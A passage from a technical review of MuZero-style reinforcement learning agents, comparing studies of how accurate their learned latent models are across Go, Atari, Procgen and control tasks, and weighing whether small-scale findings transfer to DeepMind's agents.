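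He et al. found a larger gap between learned and real models in CartPole and LunarLander. The value network is a likely reason for the difference, since it lets the search avoid the long rollouts that He et al. used. But the tasks and agents also differed, so comparing the two studies isn't enough to determine how much the value network protects the search from model errors.

### The collapse under breadth-first search

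Hamrick and colleagues then replaced the tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every move at one depth before going deeper. Their version ignored the policy prior and chose the move with the highest value found rather than the most visited move. Scores collapsed with any amount of search, whether it used the learned model or the simulator.

Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations are enough to evaluate every possible move once. Choosing the move with the highest value was far worse than following the policy prior, even when the real rules supplied the next positions. That version doesn't use *g*, so the errors must come from the value network. Hamrick and colleagues concluded that the network's errors are larger for moves the policy rarely makes.

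Picking the highest value makes such errors costly. Suppose one move is worth 0.80 and four others are worth 0.60, and that the value network is wrong by 0.15 each time, upwards or downwards with equal probability. The agent errs whenever it underrates the good move and overrates at least one of the others, which happens with probability

$$\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac1{16}\right)\approx 47\%.$$

A good policy prior would choose correctly much more often without any search.

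In DeepMind's agents, the values of unfamiliar moves were unreliable even when the transitions were exact. This is another cause of failure, which He and colleagues had excluded from their tests of unguided search by removing the value network.

Unfamiliar positions caused similar problems. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Search with the learned model raised scores very slightly up to 125 simulations, but beyond that scores dropped sharply. Search with the simulator raised scores more, and they began to decline only at 3,125 simulations. The learned model was therefore one source of error. But agents using the simulator still scored much lower than agents trained on the test mazes, so the policy and values also did not fully generalize to the new mazes.

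### Adding a reconstruction loss

In an appendix, Hamrick and colleagues tested whether their conclusions depended on the fact that MuZero isn't trained to predict observations. They added a decoder that predicted future observations from the unrolled states, and trained it jointly with the agent. The decoder predicted pixels for Minipacman and Sokoban, and the numbers describing the body's state for the three simulated bodies. They retrained the Learn, Learn+Data and full versions of each agent.

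Adding reconstruction hardly changed final scores in most cases, but agents began improving sooner in every task except Humanoid. The clearest change was in Acrobot, where the Learn agent had earned no more reward than an untrained agent without reconstruction and began to earn some with it. Hamrick and colleagues inferred that the original model had been too inaccurate for the Learn agent's use of it, so errors built up over several steps, and that reconstruction made the model more accurate without changing the role of planning.

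They drew this from rewards and learning curves and didn't report prediction errors for the two kinds of model. Acrobot also gives reward very rarely, so plain MuZero has little to learn from at first. The reconstruction loss could have helped by giving *h* and *g* a training signal before any reward arrived, as the added losses seem to have done in MountainCar and LunarLander. In that case, a fully trained plain agent might have a model just as good for planning. The similar scores on tasks where both agents learned well show that MuZero doesn't need to reconstruct its observations, though it may still keep the same information.

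### Decoding latent states on Procgen

DeepMind examined that information in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, by Ankesh Anand, Jacob Walker and colleagues, its most direct study of MuZero's latent states. The agents used the MuZero variant with reanalysis and played Procgen, a set of 16 Atari-like games that generate new levels automatically. Each agent trained on 500 levels of a game for 30 million frames and then played levels it had never seen.

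Anand and colleagues trained a pixel decoder alongside the plain agent but blocked its gradient so that it couldn't change the agent's latent states. They compared the decoder's images with those from an agent trained jointly with a reconstruction loss. The images showed the current step and five steps ahead in two games, Chaser (a maze game with enemies to avoid) and Climber (a platform game).

In Chaser, the agent with the reconstruction loss kept track of the player's character for several steps, while the plain agent's latent states contained the character's precise position only at the current step. Across the two games, the reconstruction loss seemed mainly to preserve small details, such as the positions of characters and enemies.

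This result is harder to reconcile with value equivalence than the omission of a lamp, because the character's position affects which rewards it can reach, and its movement should follow largely from the actions that *g* receives. Anand and colleagues found the result somewhat surprising for that reason. They suggested that in complex games with varied levels, rewards alone may not be enough to learn even the parts of the dynamics that the task requires.

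However, the comparison favoured the agent with the joint loss, because the two decoders were trained to minimise different errors. The plain agent's decoder minimised the mean squared error over the screen, while the joint loss added the error of the worst pixel. A missing character, like the missing Breakout ball, hardly affects the mean but can raise the worst-pixel error to its maximum. Still, the plain agent's decoder did draw the character at the current step, so it wasn't simply ignoring small objects, and the unrolled state had most likely lost at least some precision. It's impossible to say how much from pictures of only two games, with no measured error.

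### Scores with self-supervised losses

Anand and colleagues also trained agents with two losses that compare latent states instead of pixels. The contrastive loss trains the model to pick out the encoding of the real future screen from encodings of unrelated screens. The self-predictive loss is a consistency loss that, like EfficientZero's, compares projections of the latent states. Q-learning agents, which didn't search, served as a comparison. The scores below are for unseen levels, on a scale where 0 and 1 are the benchmark's minimum and maximum for each game.

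| Agent | Chaser | Climber | Mean of 16 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Q-learning with a five-step model | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Plain MuZero | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| MuZero with reconstruction | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| MuZero with contrastive loss | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| MuZero with self-predictive loss | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.64 |

In an appendix, DeepMind attributes plain MuZero's poor scores in several games to a poor model whose errors compound during planning, and cites the decoded pictures as confirmation. Climber fits that explanation, since the reconstruction loss nearly doubled the score. Chaser doesn't fit it well. The reconstruction loss made the pictures there more accurate by preserving the character's position, but it left the typical score unchanged, while the two latent losses nearly quadrupled it.

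The Q-learning results make the cause harder to identify. Adding a five-step model like MuZero's to a Q-learning agent raised its mean score from 0.36 to 0.45, even though the agent never searched with the model. Training a model can therefore improve an agent's encoded states even if no planner uses the model. The self-supervised losses also train *h*, so some of their benefit may come from better encoding of unfamiliar levels rather than more accurate unrolling. In Chaser, the Q-learning agent with a model scored far above plain MuZero. Searching with a poor model may have lowered MuZero's score, but the two agents also had different training targets.

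On the 500 training levels, plain MuZero had a mean score of 0.72 and the agents with added losses had means of 0.75 to 0.79, a much smaller gap than on new levels. The plain objective was thus nearly sufficient for levels the agent had trained on. Go, chess and shogi always use the same board and rules, so the failure on Procgen is weak evidence about DeepMind's board-game agents. It is more relevant to claims that a MuZero model will remain accurate when the environment changes.

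A more detailed model didn't always help with new situations either. Anand and colleagues also trained agents on simulated robot-arm tasks and tested them on tasks with new reward functions. With 45 training tasks, the success rate without further training was 17.7% for plain MuZero and 18.5% for MuZero with reconstruction. With ten training tasks, the rates were 26.5% and 25.0%, respectively. One explanation they gave was that a model trained through task rewards may over-represent the features that mattered in the old tasks.

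### Values computed at different depths

Another DeepMind study measured disagreement inside the model without a decoder. Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, computed several values for the same situation by unrolling the model for different numbers of steps:

$$\hat v^k=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma^{i-1}r^i+\gamma^k v(s^k).$$

With *k* = 0, the value comes directly from the encoded state. With *k* = 5, it combines five predicted rewards with the value of the state the model predicts after five steps. If the model and the value network were perfect, the six values from *k* = 0 to *k* = 5 would agree. Filos and colleagues used the standard deviation of the six values to measure how uncertain the agent should be.

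Their main agent for this test was Muesli, which uses a MuZero-style model but looks only one step ahead to improve its policy. As *Self-Consistent Models and Values* (2021) points out, neither Muesli nor MuZero has a loss on the latent states, so Muesli is closer to plain MuZero in this respect than EfficientZero is. After 100 million frames on five Procgen games, the values agreed closely on the training levels but less closely on new ones. Training on more levels reduced the disagreement on new levels, and lower disagreement was associated with better scores.

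This result is a quantitative counterpart to the Procgen pictures, and it supports He and colleagues' finding that the model is less reliable away from familiar data. But it compares the agent's predictions only with one another, so if the true value is 4 and all six estimates are 10, the disagreement is zero. The close agreement on training levels is also unsurprising, because training pushes all these predictions towards targets from the same recorded games. The test covers at most five steps, so it provides no evidence about the depths that DeepMind's Go searches reached.

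Filos and colleagues also found support for averaging values from different depths when they tested a value prediction network, an earlier kind of agent that the MuZero paper calls perhaps MuZero's closest precursor. In a simplified version of Breakout, training on the average of estimates from depths of up to five steps gave a mean score of 22.0, compared with 13.8 for one-step estimates alone and 4.2 for five-step estimates alone. Averaging also helped Guei and colleagues' Go and Gomoku agents, although there it took place in a search tree rather than in training.

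### Models that allow for chance

DeepMind's later work on this family of agents has mostly changed the model instead of examining the original one. *Vector Quantized Models for Planning* (2021) uses discrete codes to represent the different possible effects of an action. In a form of chess where the opponent is part of the environment, this method clearly outperformed a version of MuZero trained on stored games.

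In MuZero's usual setup, the search chooses moves for both players, so each move leads to exactly one board. In that form of chess, the opponent is part of the environment, so the same move can lead to many boards, and a deterministic *g* has to represent them all with a single latent state. The theory supporting such a state covers only one step. The lower score is consistent with that weakness, but it doesn't show what the latent states contained.

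*Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Antonoglou, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2022) introduced Stochastic MuZero, which matched or beat the best earlier results in 2048 and backgammon. In Go, which has no chance events, it performed the same as standard MuZero, so the simpler deterministic model doesn't seem to have made DeepMind's agent any weaker at that game.

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) avoids MuZero's unreadable states by using a language model instead of a game engine to keep track of the board, the legal moves and the result during the search. As of late 2026, DeepMind does not appear to have published decoded boards, probes or distances between encoded and unrolled states for its MuZero agents in Go, chess or shogi.

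## How training budget, reanalysis and architecture differ, and what that changes

Applying the findings from outside DeepMind to its board-game agents means extrapolating from much smaller agents. The risk depends on how long the agents trained, how they reused old games, and how large their networks and latent states were.

### The agents side by side

The figures for DeepMind's agents come from the 2019 version of *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model*. "Positions sampled" is the number of training steps multiplied by the batch size. A dash means that the figure is not in the main text of the relevant paper.

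| Agent | Experience | Training steps | Batch size | Positions sampled | Simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's MuZero, Go | — | 1 million | 2,048 | 2.05 billion | 800 |
| DeepMind's MuZero, Atari | 20 billion frames | 1 million | 1,024 | 1.02 billion | 50 |
| MuZero Reanalyze, Atari | 200 million frames | 1 million | 1,024 | 1.02 billion | 50 |
| EfficientZero, Atari | 400,000 frames | 100,000 | — | — | — |
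| Guei and colleagues, Go and Gomoku | 300 rounds of self-play | 60,000 | 512 | 31 million | 16 |
| Guei and colleagues, Atari | 300 rounds of self-play | 60,000 | 512 | 31 million | 18 |
| He and colleagues, CartPole | — | 100,000 | 128 | 13 million | — |
| He and colleagues, LunarLander | — | 1 million | 64 | 64 million | — |
| He and colleagues, Breakout | — | 500,000 | — | — | — |
| de Vries and colleagues, CartPole | 1,600 episodes | 3,200 | 128 | 0.4 million | 11 |
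| de Vries and colleagues, MountainCar | 20,000 episodes | 40,000 | 128 | 5 million | 11 |

The networks, the hardware and the results differ just as much.

| Agent | Network | Numbers in the latent state | Hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's MuZero, Go | 16 residual blocks | 92,416 | 1,016 TPUs | Slightly stronger than AlphaZero |
| DeepMind's MuZero, Atari | 16 residual blocks | 9,216 | 40 TPUs, 12 hours | Ms. Pac-Man 243,401 |
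| MuZero Reanalyze, Atari | 16 residual blocks | 9,216 | 40 TPUs, 12 hours | Median 731% of human score |
| EfficientZero, Atari | — | At least a few hundred | — | Ms. Pac-Man 1,281 |
| Guei and colleagues, Go and Gomoku | 3 residual blocks | — | 4 graphics cards | Compared only with their own baseline |
| Guei and colleagues, Atari | 2 residual blocks | — | 4 graphics cards | Ms. Pac-Man 4,529 |
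| He and colleagues, CartPole | Layers of 16 units | 8 | 8 processors, 3 hours | Nearly optimal |
| He and colleagues, LunarLander | Layers of 64 units | 10 | 8 processors, 20 hours | Nearly optimal |
| He and colleagues, Breakout | EfficientZero's code | — | 2 graphics cards, 48 processors, 40 hours | Nearly optimal |
| de Vries and colleagues | 2 layers of 32 units | 4 or 8 | Processors only, half a day | CartPole solved about 75% of the time |

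DeepMind's Atari agents sampled about 33 times as many positions as Guei and colleagues' agents, and its Go agent about 67 times as many. The Go agent sampled 400 times as many as the MountainCar agents. The gap in experience is even larger, since DeepMind's Atari agents trained on twenty billion frames, which is more than ten years of continuous play and 50,000 times as many frames as EfficientZero used.

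This affects the score more in some games than in others. In Pong, DeepMind's agent scored 21, and the agent from Guei and colleagues scored 19.7. In Breakout, the scores were 864 and 359. In Ms. Pac-Man, DeepMind's score was 54 times as high. On a scale where random play is 0% and the human reference is 100%, the two Ms. Pac-Man scores are about 3,660% and 64%. An agent that plays below human level may have learned much less about the ghosts than one that plays far above it.

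The evaluation protocols differ too. DeepMind averaged 1,000 games per title, each beginning with up to 30 idle actions, and searched with 50 simulations. Guei and colleagues averaged the last 100 games of self-play, where the agent searched with 18 simulations and still chose some moves at random to explore. When DeepMind started games from positions in human play instead of with idle actions, its Boxing score fell from 100 to 57, but its Ms. Pac-Man score fell only from 243,401 to 230,650. Starting positions therefore can't explain a 54-fold difference in Ms. Pac-Man.

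DeepMind's own agents also vary in size. Hamrick and colleagues' Ms. Pac-Man agent sampled 307 million positions and used five residual blocks in its dynamics network. Its score was ten times that of Guei and colleagues' agent but less than a fifth of the 2019 agent's.

### More training and narrower data

Longer training should make the model more accurate on the moves the agent plays, but it also changes which moves those are. As the policy prior improves, the search concentrates its visits on fewer moves. DeepMind's Atari agents narrowed the choice further by lowering the temperature *T* from 1 for the first 500,000 training steps to 0.5 for the next 250,000 and 0.25 for the rest. In a made-up search of 50 simulations, the probabilities of playing three moves would change as follows.

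| Move | Visits | *T* = 1 | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 60% | 78% | 94% |
| B | 15 | 30% | 20% | 5.9% |
| C | 5 | 10% | 2.2% | 0.07% |

The probability of choosing move C falls from one in ten to about one in 1,400, although the search's evaluation of the move is unchanged.

Older, more varied games did not stay in the training data for long. DeepMind's Atari agents kept the latest 125,000 sequences of 200 moves, or 25 million moves. Each agent trained on about 20 billion frames at four frames per move, so it made about five billion moves, or 5,000 per training step on average. The stored sequences therefore covered only about the last 5,000 of a million training steps. For most of the final quarter of training, the model learned only from games played at the lowest temperature.

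He et al. kept the temperature at 1 throughout for Breakout, so their data was more varied than DeepMind's in this respect. They still found larger errors on unlikely moves, and the trend seemed to strengthen with training. This is a reason to expect the same weakness in DeepMind's Atari agents, perhaps in a stronger form.

The volume of data has the opposite effect. If every position had a move like C, a store of 25 million moves would still contain about 18,000 examples of it. A large network could learn a lot from those, whereas a small agent might see only a handful. So DeepMind's models are probably more accurate than the open ones on ordinary play, but it's hard to say whether they are more or less accurate on rare moves.

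Measurements made during training don't settle this. The CartPole errors that He and colleagues measured fell during training, but the later policies were also easier to predict. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* remarks that with more data, the consistency loss still speeds up training, the value prefix helps mainly early on, and correcting old targets is unnecessary. Some of EfficientZero's changes thus seem to compensate for a shortage of data that DeepMind's largest agents didn't have. But the remark concerns performance, not what latent states contain.

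### How reanalysis works

A stored game contains the search results of the agent that played it. After more training, a new search of the same position may give a better policy, so MuZero Reanalyze searches stored positions again to learn more from old games.

1. It encodes the old observation with the current *h* and runs a new search with the current networks.
2. It uses the new visit distribution as the policy target in 80% of updates.
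3. It computes the value target from the stored rewards and a recent copy of the networks, called the target network.
4. It unrolls the model along the moves in the stored game and trains it on the resulting targets.

With $v^-$ for the target network's value, the value target is

$$z_t=u_{t+1}+\gamma u_{t+2}+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}u_{t+n}+\gamma^n v^-_{t+n}.$$

DeepMind shortened *n* from ten steps to five, so fewer rewards came from the old policy. It also reduced the weight of the value loss to 0.25 to avoid overfitting.

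Suppose an old Ms. Pac-Man search gave 60% of its visits to "left" and 40% to "right", and a new search gives them 10% and 90%. Averaged over updates, the policy target becomes

$$0.8\times10\%+0.2\times60\%=20\%$$

for "left" and 80% for "right". But if the old agent went left, the stored game still shows only what happened after going left. The model therefore keeps learning the consequences of a move that the current agent would seldom choose.

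This should make the model more accurate on unfamiliar moves, but only if some earlier agent tried them, because reanalysis can't supply the consequences of moves that nobody played. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that when the data leaves out important actions, planning with a biased model can push the policy in the wrong direction. The new policy targets come from searches inside the learned model, so if the model overestimates a bad move, reanalysis can raise that move's probability in the policy prior. Playing new games would expose the mistake, which might go uncorrected in more passes over the old ones.

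Reanalysis also came with much heavier reuse of data. Schrittwieser and colleagues give 2.0 samples per stored state, against 0.1 without reanalysis. These figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, because a million batches of 1,024 would be about 20 samples per move with reanalysis (50 million moves) and about 0.2 without it (five billion moves). They may have counted samples differently, or the batch size may have changed. By either calculation, Reanalyze reused its data at least 20 times as heavily.

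Ye and colleagues found that EfficientZero's value targets were less accurate for older games of Up'n Down. Without correction, the error was 0.657 for games from training step 20,000 and 0.441 for games from step 100,000. Their correction lowered these errors to 0.569 and 0.397. The gap between older and newer games was larger than the improvement from the correction, but the games also visited different positions, which may have been easier or harder to value.

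Neither DeepMind's largest-budget Atari agent, which had a constant supply of new games, nor its board-game agents used reanalysis. The agents trained by He and colleagues did, so they are closer in this respect to MuZero Reanalyze. Guei and colleagues list no reanalysis setting, and the 2023 description of their codebase names reanalysis as a future extension. De Vries and colleagues kept only the last ten rounds of play, or 200 episodes.

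The difference gives little reason to dismiss He and colleagues' results. Reanalysis should, if anything, make a model more accurate for old policies, and their models were inaccurate on those policies anyway. But their stores were small, with only 500 games for CartPole and LunarLander, so much of the early behaviour would have disappeared before reanalysis could use it. None of the studies in the tables trained the same agent with and without reanalysis and compared the latent states.

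### What a larger latent state can hold

DeepMind's MuZero uses latent states arranged like a board or a small picture, while the agents for control problems use short lists of numbers. A Go agent's latent state is large enough that it doesn't have to merge situations to fit them in, unlike the four-number latent state of a CartPole agent.

In Go the latent state is larger than the observation. The stones on the last eight boards fit into 16 planes, while the latent state has 256, so *h* could copy every stone and have 240 planes left over. In Atari the observation has 96×96×128 numbers, or about 1.18 million, and *h* compresses them into 6×6×256, or 9,216. Each of the 36 cells covers 16×16 pixels, so *h* has to encode the exact position of a ball inside that area in the values of the planes, and the dynamics network has to update those values as the ball moves.

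This is another reason to expect boards to decode better than screens. It applies to DeepMind's agents as well as the open ones, because it follows from network design and observation size. It shows that a Go agent has enough space to keep a copy of the board, but not that it keeps one.

A larger latent state doesn't by itself make encoded and unrolled states similar either, because the extra numbers could equally hold a marker that distinguishes the two.

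The depth of the dynamics network also limits how far information can travel across the board in one application. A 3×3 convolution combines each point with its immediate neighbours, so information can travel one point per convolution. Each residual block has two convolutions, so three blocks can carry information six points and 16 blocks can carry it 32. The greatest distance is eight points on a 9×9 board and 18 on a 19×19 board. Allowing for a convolution or two outside the blocks, one application of a three-block network can only just cover a 9×9 board, while DeepMind's 16-block network can easily cover a 19×19 board.

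In Go, one stone can capture a long chain, and whether it does may depend on an empty point at the chain's far end. A shallow network may be unable to compute this in one step unless the latent state already records how many empty points each chain touches. DeepMind's deeper network has more layers in which to recompute that count. The extra depth could plausibly help a larger agent track the board accurately over more moves, but nobody seems to have measured decoding errors while changing only the number of blocks.

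### AlphaZero and MuZero in the same code

The most useful score comparison among open agents uses a single codebase. In *MiniZero*, Wu, Guei and colleagues (2023) trained AlphaZero and MuZero agents on 9×9 Go and Othello. All the agents used networks with three residual blocks and trained for 60,000 steps on 600,000 self-play games. A gap in strength between the two therefore suggests how much strength MuZero loses by learning the rules, which AlphaZero is given.

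In Go, with 200 simulations per move in training, MuZero and AlphaZero were about equally strong. In Othello, AlphaZero was clearly stronger. Wu and colleagues suggested that Othello's board changes too much on each turn for the dynamics network to learn the transitions easily. The network's shallow depth could add to the problem, since a piece at one edge can determine whether a whole line flips, and three blocks barely carry information across the board. With sixteen blocks, MuZero might match AlphaZero.

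Learning the rules of Go did not obviously weaken the agent at either training budget. This agrees with DeepMind's result, which is encouraging for comparisons between the two. The Othello result, however, is a reason not to generalize this to all board games.

Wu and colleagues also tested Gumbel MuZero, a variant designed to improve its policy even with very few simulations. Trained with two simulations per move, it was the weakest of their six Go agents. They suggested that two simulations are too few for the networks to learn the game. The amount of search in training may therefore affect the quality of the model as well as the policy, and DeepMind's Go agent searched 50 times as much per move as Guei and colleagues' agents.

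Wu and colleagues reported that their Atari agents nearly matched DeepMind's published scores in seven games (Boxing, Freeway, Hero, Pong, Private Eye, Enduro and Solaris), with two residual blocks instead of 16 and 15 million frames instead of 20 billion. Their settings give 300 rounds of 250 sequences of 200 moves, or 15 million moves in total, so the 15 million may count moves rather than frames. If each move lasts four frames, as it does for DeepMind's agents, then DeepMind's agents had about 330 times as much experience, not 1,300 times.

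These matches are only weak evidence that the training budget matters little. In Pong and Boxing, DeepMind's agent has the highest possible score. In Solaris it scored 57, which is easy to match because random play scores 1,236. In Private Eye it reached only 22% of the human reference. In other games the gap is large. In Centipede, Wu and colleagues' best agent scored about 49,800 and DeepMind's about 1.16 million. Over all 57 games, Wu and colleagues' Gumbel agents with 18 simulations had a mean score of 396% of the human reference, against 4,999% for DeepMind's MuZero.

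### Variation between runs

Two agents with identical settings can differ because each starts from its own random weights and trains on its own games. Hamrick and colleagues trained ten agents per task and report the worst and best results.

| Task | Worst | Median | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 41,840 | 45,347 | 50,584 |
| Hero | 16,105 | 29,917 | 37,181 |
| 9×9 Go (games won) | 70% | 72% | 77% |
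| Sokoban (levels solved) | 96% | 97% | 98% |
| Acrobot | 591 | 620 | 633 |

The agents' scores vary little in most tasks, but in Hero the best agent scored more than twice as much as the worst. Testing without search can also increase the spread. In Acrobot, scores without search ranged from 139 to 291, so agents that scored almost the same with search had quite different policy priors.

The 2019 paper shows ten training runs for each of five Atari games, but it gives most per-game results without any spread across runs. It does not report how latent states differ between runs.

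De Vries and colleagues found MuZero and AlphaZero rather unstable to train, with results that depended strongly on the settings and initial weights. They repeatedly saw encoded and unrolled states follow separate paths, so that finding doesn't rest on a single agent. Wu and colleagues appear to have trained only one agent per setting in the board games. Their error bars reflect the uncertainty from playing 200 test games but leave out any variation between training runs.

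A simple calculation shows how far repeated runs can go. If all of *n* independent agents have some property, then with 95% confidence the share *p* of such agents that have it is at least

$$p\ge 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For one agent this is 5%, for ten agents 74% and for 30 agents 90%. The averages He and colleagues report over 30 agents are therefore fairly reliable for agents of that kind, although an average doesn't show that each agent had the error. The calculation assumes that the next agent comes from the same population. A Go agent trained on a thousand TPUs does not, and testing more small agents wouldn't change that.

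### Strength against simulations

Researchers have measured how playing strength changes when a trained agent searches for longer, both for DeepMind's MuZero and for open MuZero agents. This change depends on the learned model, and the two sets of curves have broadly the same shape.

Longer searches made the Go agents stronger on both sides, while in Atari the gains stopped or reversed.

The contrast between Go and Atari persists across such a large change of scale, which is the best numerical evidence for transfer. But this is evidence about whole agents rather than their learned models alone. A weak policy prior leaves more for the search to improve, so a small agent with a poor model could gain as much from searching as a large agent with a good model.

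MiniZero's results for Gravitar show how easy it is to attribute such a curve to the model without testing it. A Gumbel agent with two simulations did much better there than agents with 50. Wu and colleagues suspected that the game changes too unpredictably for an accurate dynamics network, so deeper search strays further from the real game, but they didn't compare the model's predictions with the game. In Phoenix they saw the same ordering and explained it by the agents' behaviour instead. The agent with 50 simulations stayed in a safe corner and survived, while the one with two went towards the enemy and learned to beat it.

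### Which findings depend on size

Some of the outside findings describe what MuZero's objective allows, while others were measured in particular agents. The table lists the reasons for each finding separately from the probable effect of DeepMind's larger scale.

| Finding | Main reason | Probable effect of DeepMind's scale |
|---|---|---|
| A latent state can omit features that don't affect rewards, policies or values | The loss doesn't mention them | The freedom remains, with less pressure to save space |
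| Encoded and unrolled states can lie in different regions | The loss doesn't compare them | Unknown |
| The model is less accurate on unlikely moves | The data comes from the agent's own play | Narrower data, but many more examples |
| Errors tend to grow as the model unrolls | *g* works on its own output | Smaller errors at first, probably with slower growth |
| Boards decode better than screens | Deterministic moves, simple observations and large latent states | The contrast should remain |
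| Decoded Go boards are blurred by 20 steps | Network, training and decoder | The number 20 doesn't carry over |
| A four-number latent state merges CartPole situations | Too few free numbers | Does not apply |

The rows about the objective show only what is possible in DeepMind's agents. The loss permits two separate regions but doesn't require them, so a larger agent could learn a single code even without a loss term that enforces one. Figures such as an error of 0.25 over ten steps apply only to the agents in which they were measured.

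### The case for transfer

The best case for applying the findings to DeepMind's MuZero begins with the fact that all the agents have the same three networks and train on rewards, policies and values. DeepMind, Guei and colleagues and EfficientZero all unroll five steps. A larger training budget helps the optimiser reduce this loss but doesn't change what it measures, so anything the loss leaves out at 31 million positions is still left out at two billion.

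The weaknesses also appear in agents from several codebases, which makes a programming error an unlikely cause. More importantly, DeepMind found related weaknesses in its own agents, even though its engineers built them with far more computing power than a university group has. Its Procgen agent lost track of the character's exact position after a few steps, and Hamrick and colleagues' agents misjudged moves that their policies rarely chose.

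Unfinished training doesn't explain everything at small scale either. De Vries and colleagues' MountainCar agents solved the game but still had separate latent paths, and He and colleagues' CartPole agents mispredicted rewards despite playing almost optimally. Once an agent has solved its task, training puts little further pressure on it to fix such flaws.

### The case against transfer

The sceptic's main objection is that none of the outside studies gives a slope. They show that a gap exists in certain agents, but not how it changes as the agents grow. Suppose the size of the gap follows

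$$G=G_0\,m^{-\beta},$$

where *m* is the increase in training and β is an unknown constant. For the 33-fold difference between Guei and colleagues' Atari agents and DeepMind's, β = 0 leaves the gap unchanged, β = 0.3 reduces it to about 35%, and β = 1 to 3%. A negative β would make it larger. The existing experiments fit all of these, and a smooth curve may not be the right description anyway.

β could be positive for two reasons. If the same situation has two codes, *f* has to learn its value twice, so a shared code may be easier to learn accurately once the agent has to predict many positions well. The penalty on large weights could also favor a shared code. In the two-room model, *g* needs some weight to write a marker that no other network uses, and long training gives the penalty time to remove that weight. Neither argument proves that real agents converge on one code, but both are reasons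 why results from a network of 32 units may mislead.

The Go agent is also where transfer matters most and where there is the least outside evidence. No outside study has decoded a plain MuZero agent on a 19×19 board. DeepMind's agent kept up with AlphaZero in long searches, which would have been hard if its model soon stopped representing relevant stones.

Both sides could accept a test of whether the gap shrinks as agents get larger and train for longer. It should shrink if the separate regions are simply an early stage of training, and level off above zero if they are a stable solution. A researcher could run the test in MiniZero on plain Go agents with one, three, six and 12 residual blocks, using several runs of each size and copies saved at 6,000, 20,000, 60,000 and 200,000 steps. They could then fit new decoders to the frozen encoded and unrolled states and measure reward, policy and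 value errors on both likely and unlikely moves. Even the largest of these agents would be well short of DeepMind's scale, but the results would provide a first trend to extrapolate from.
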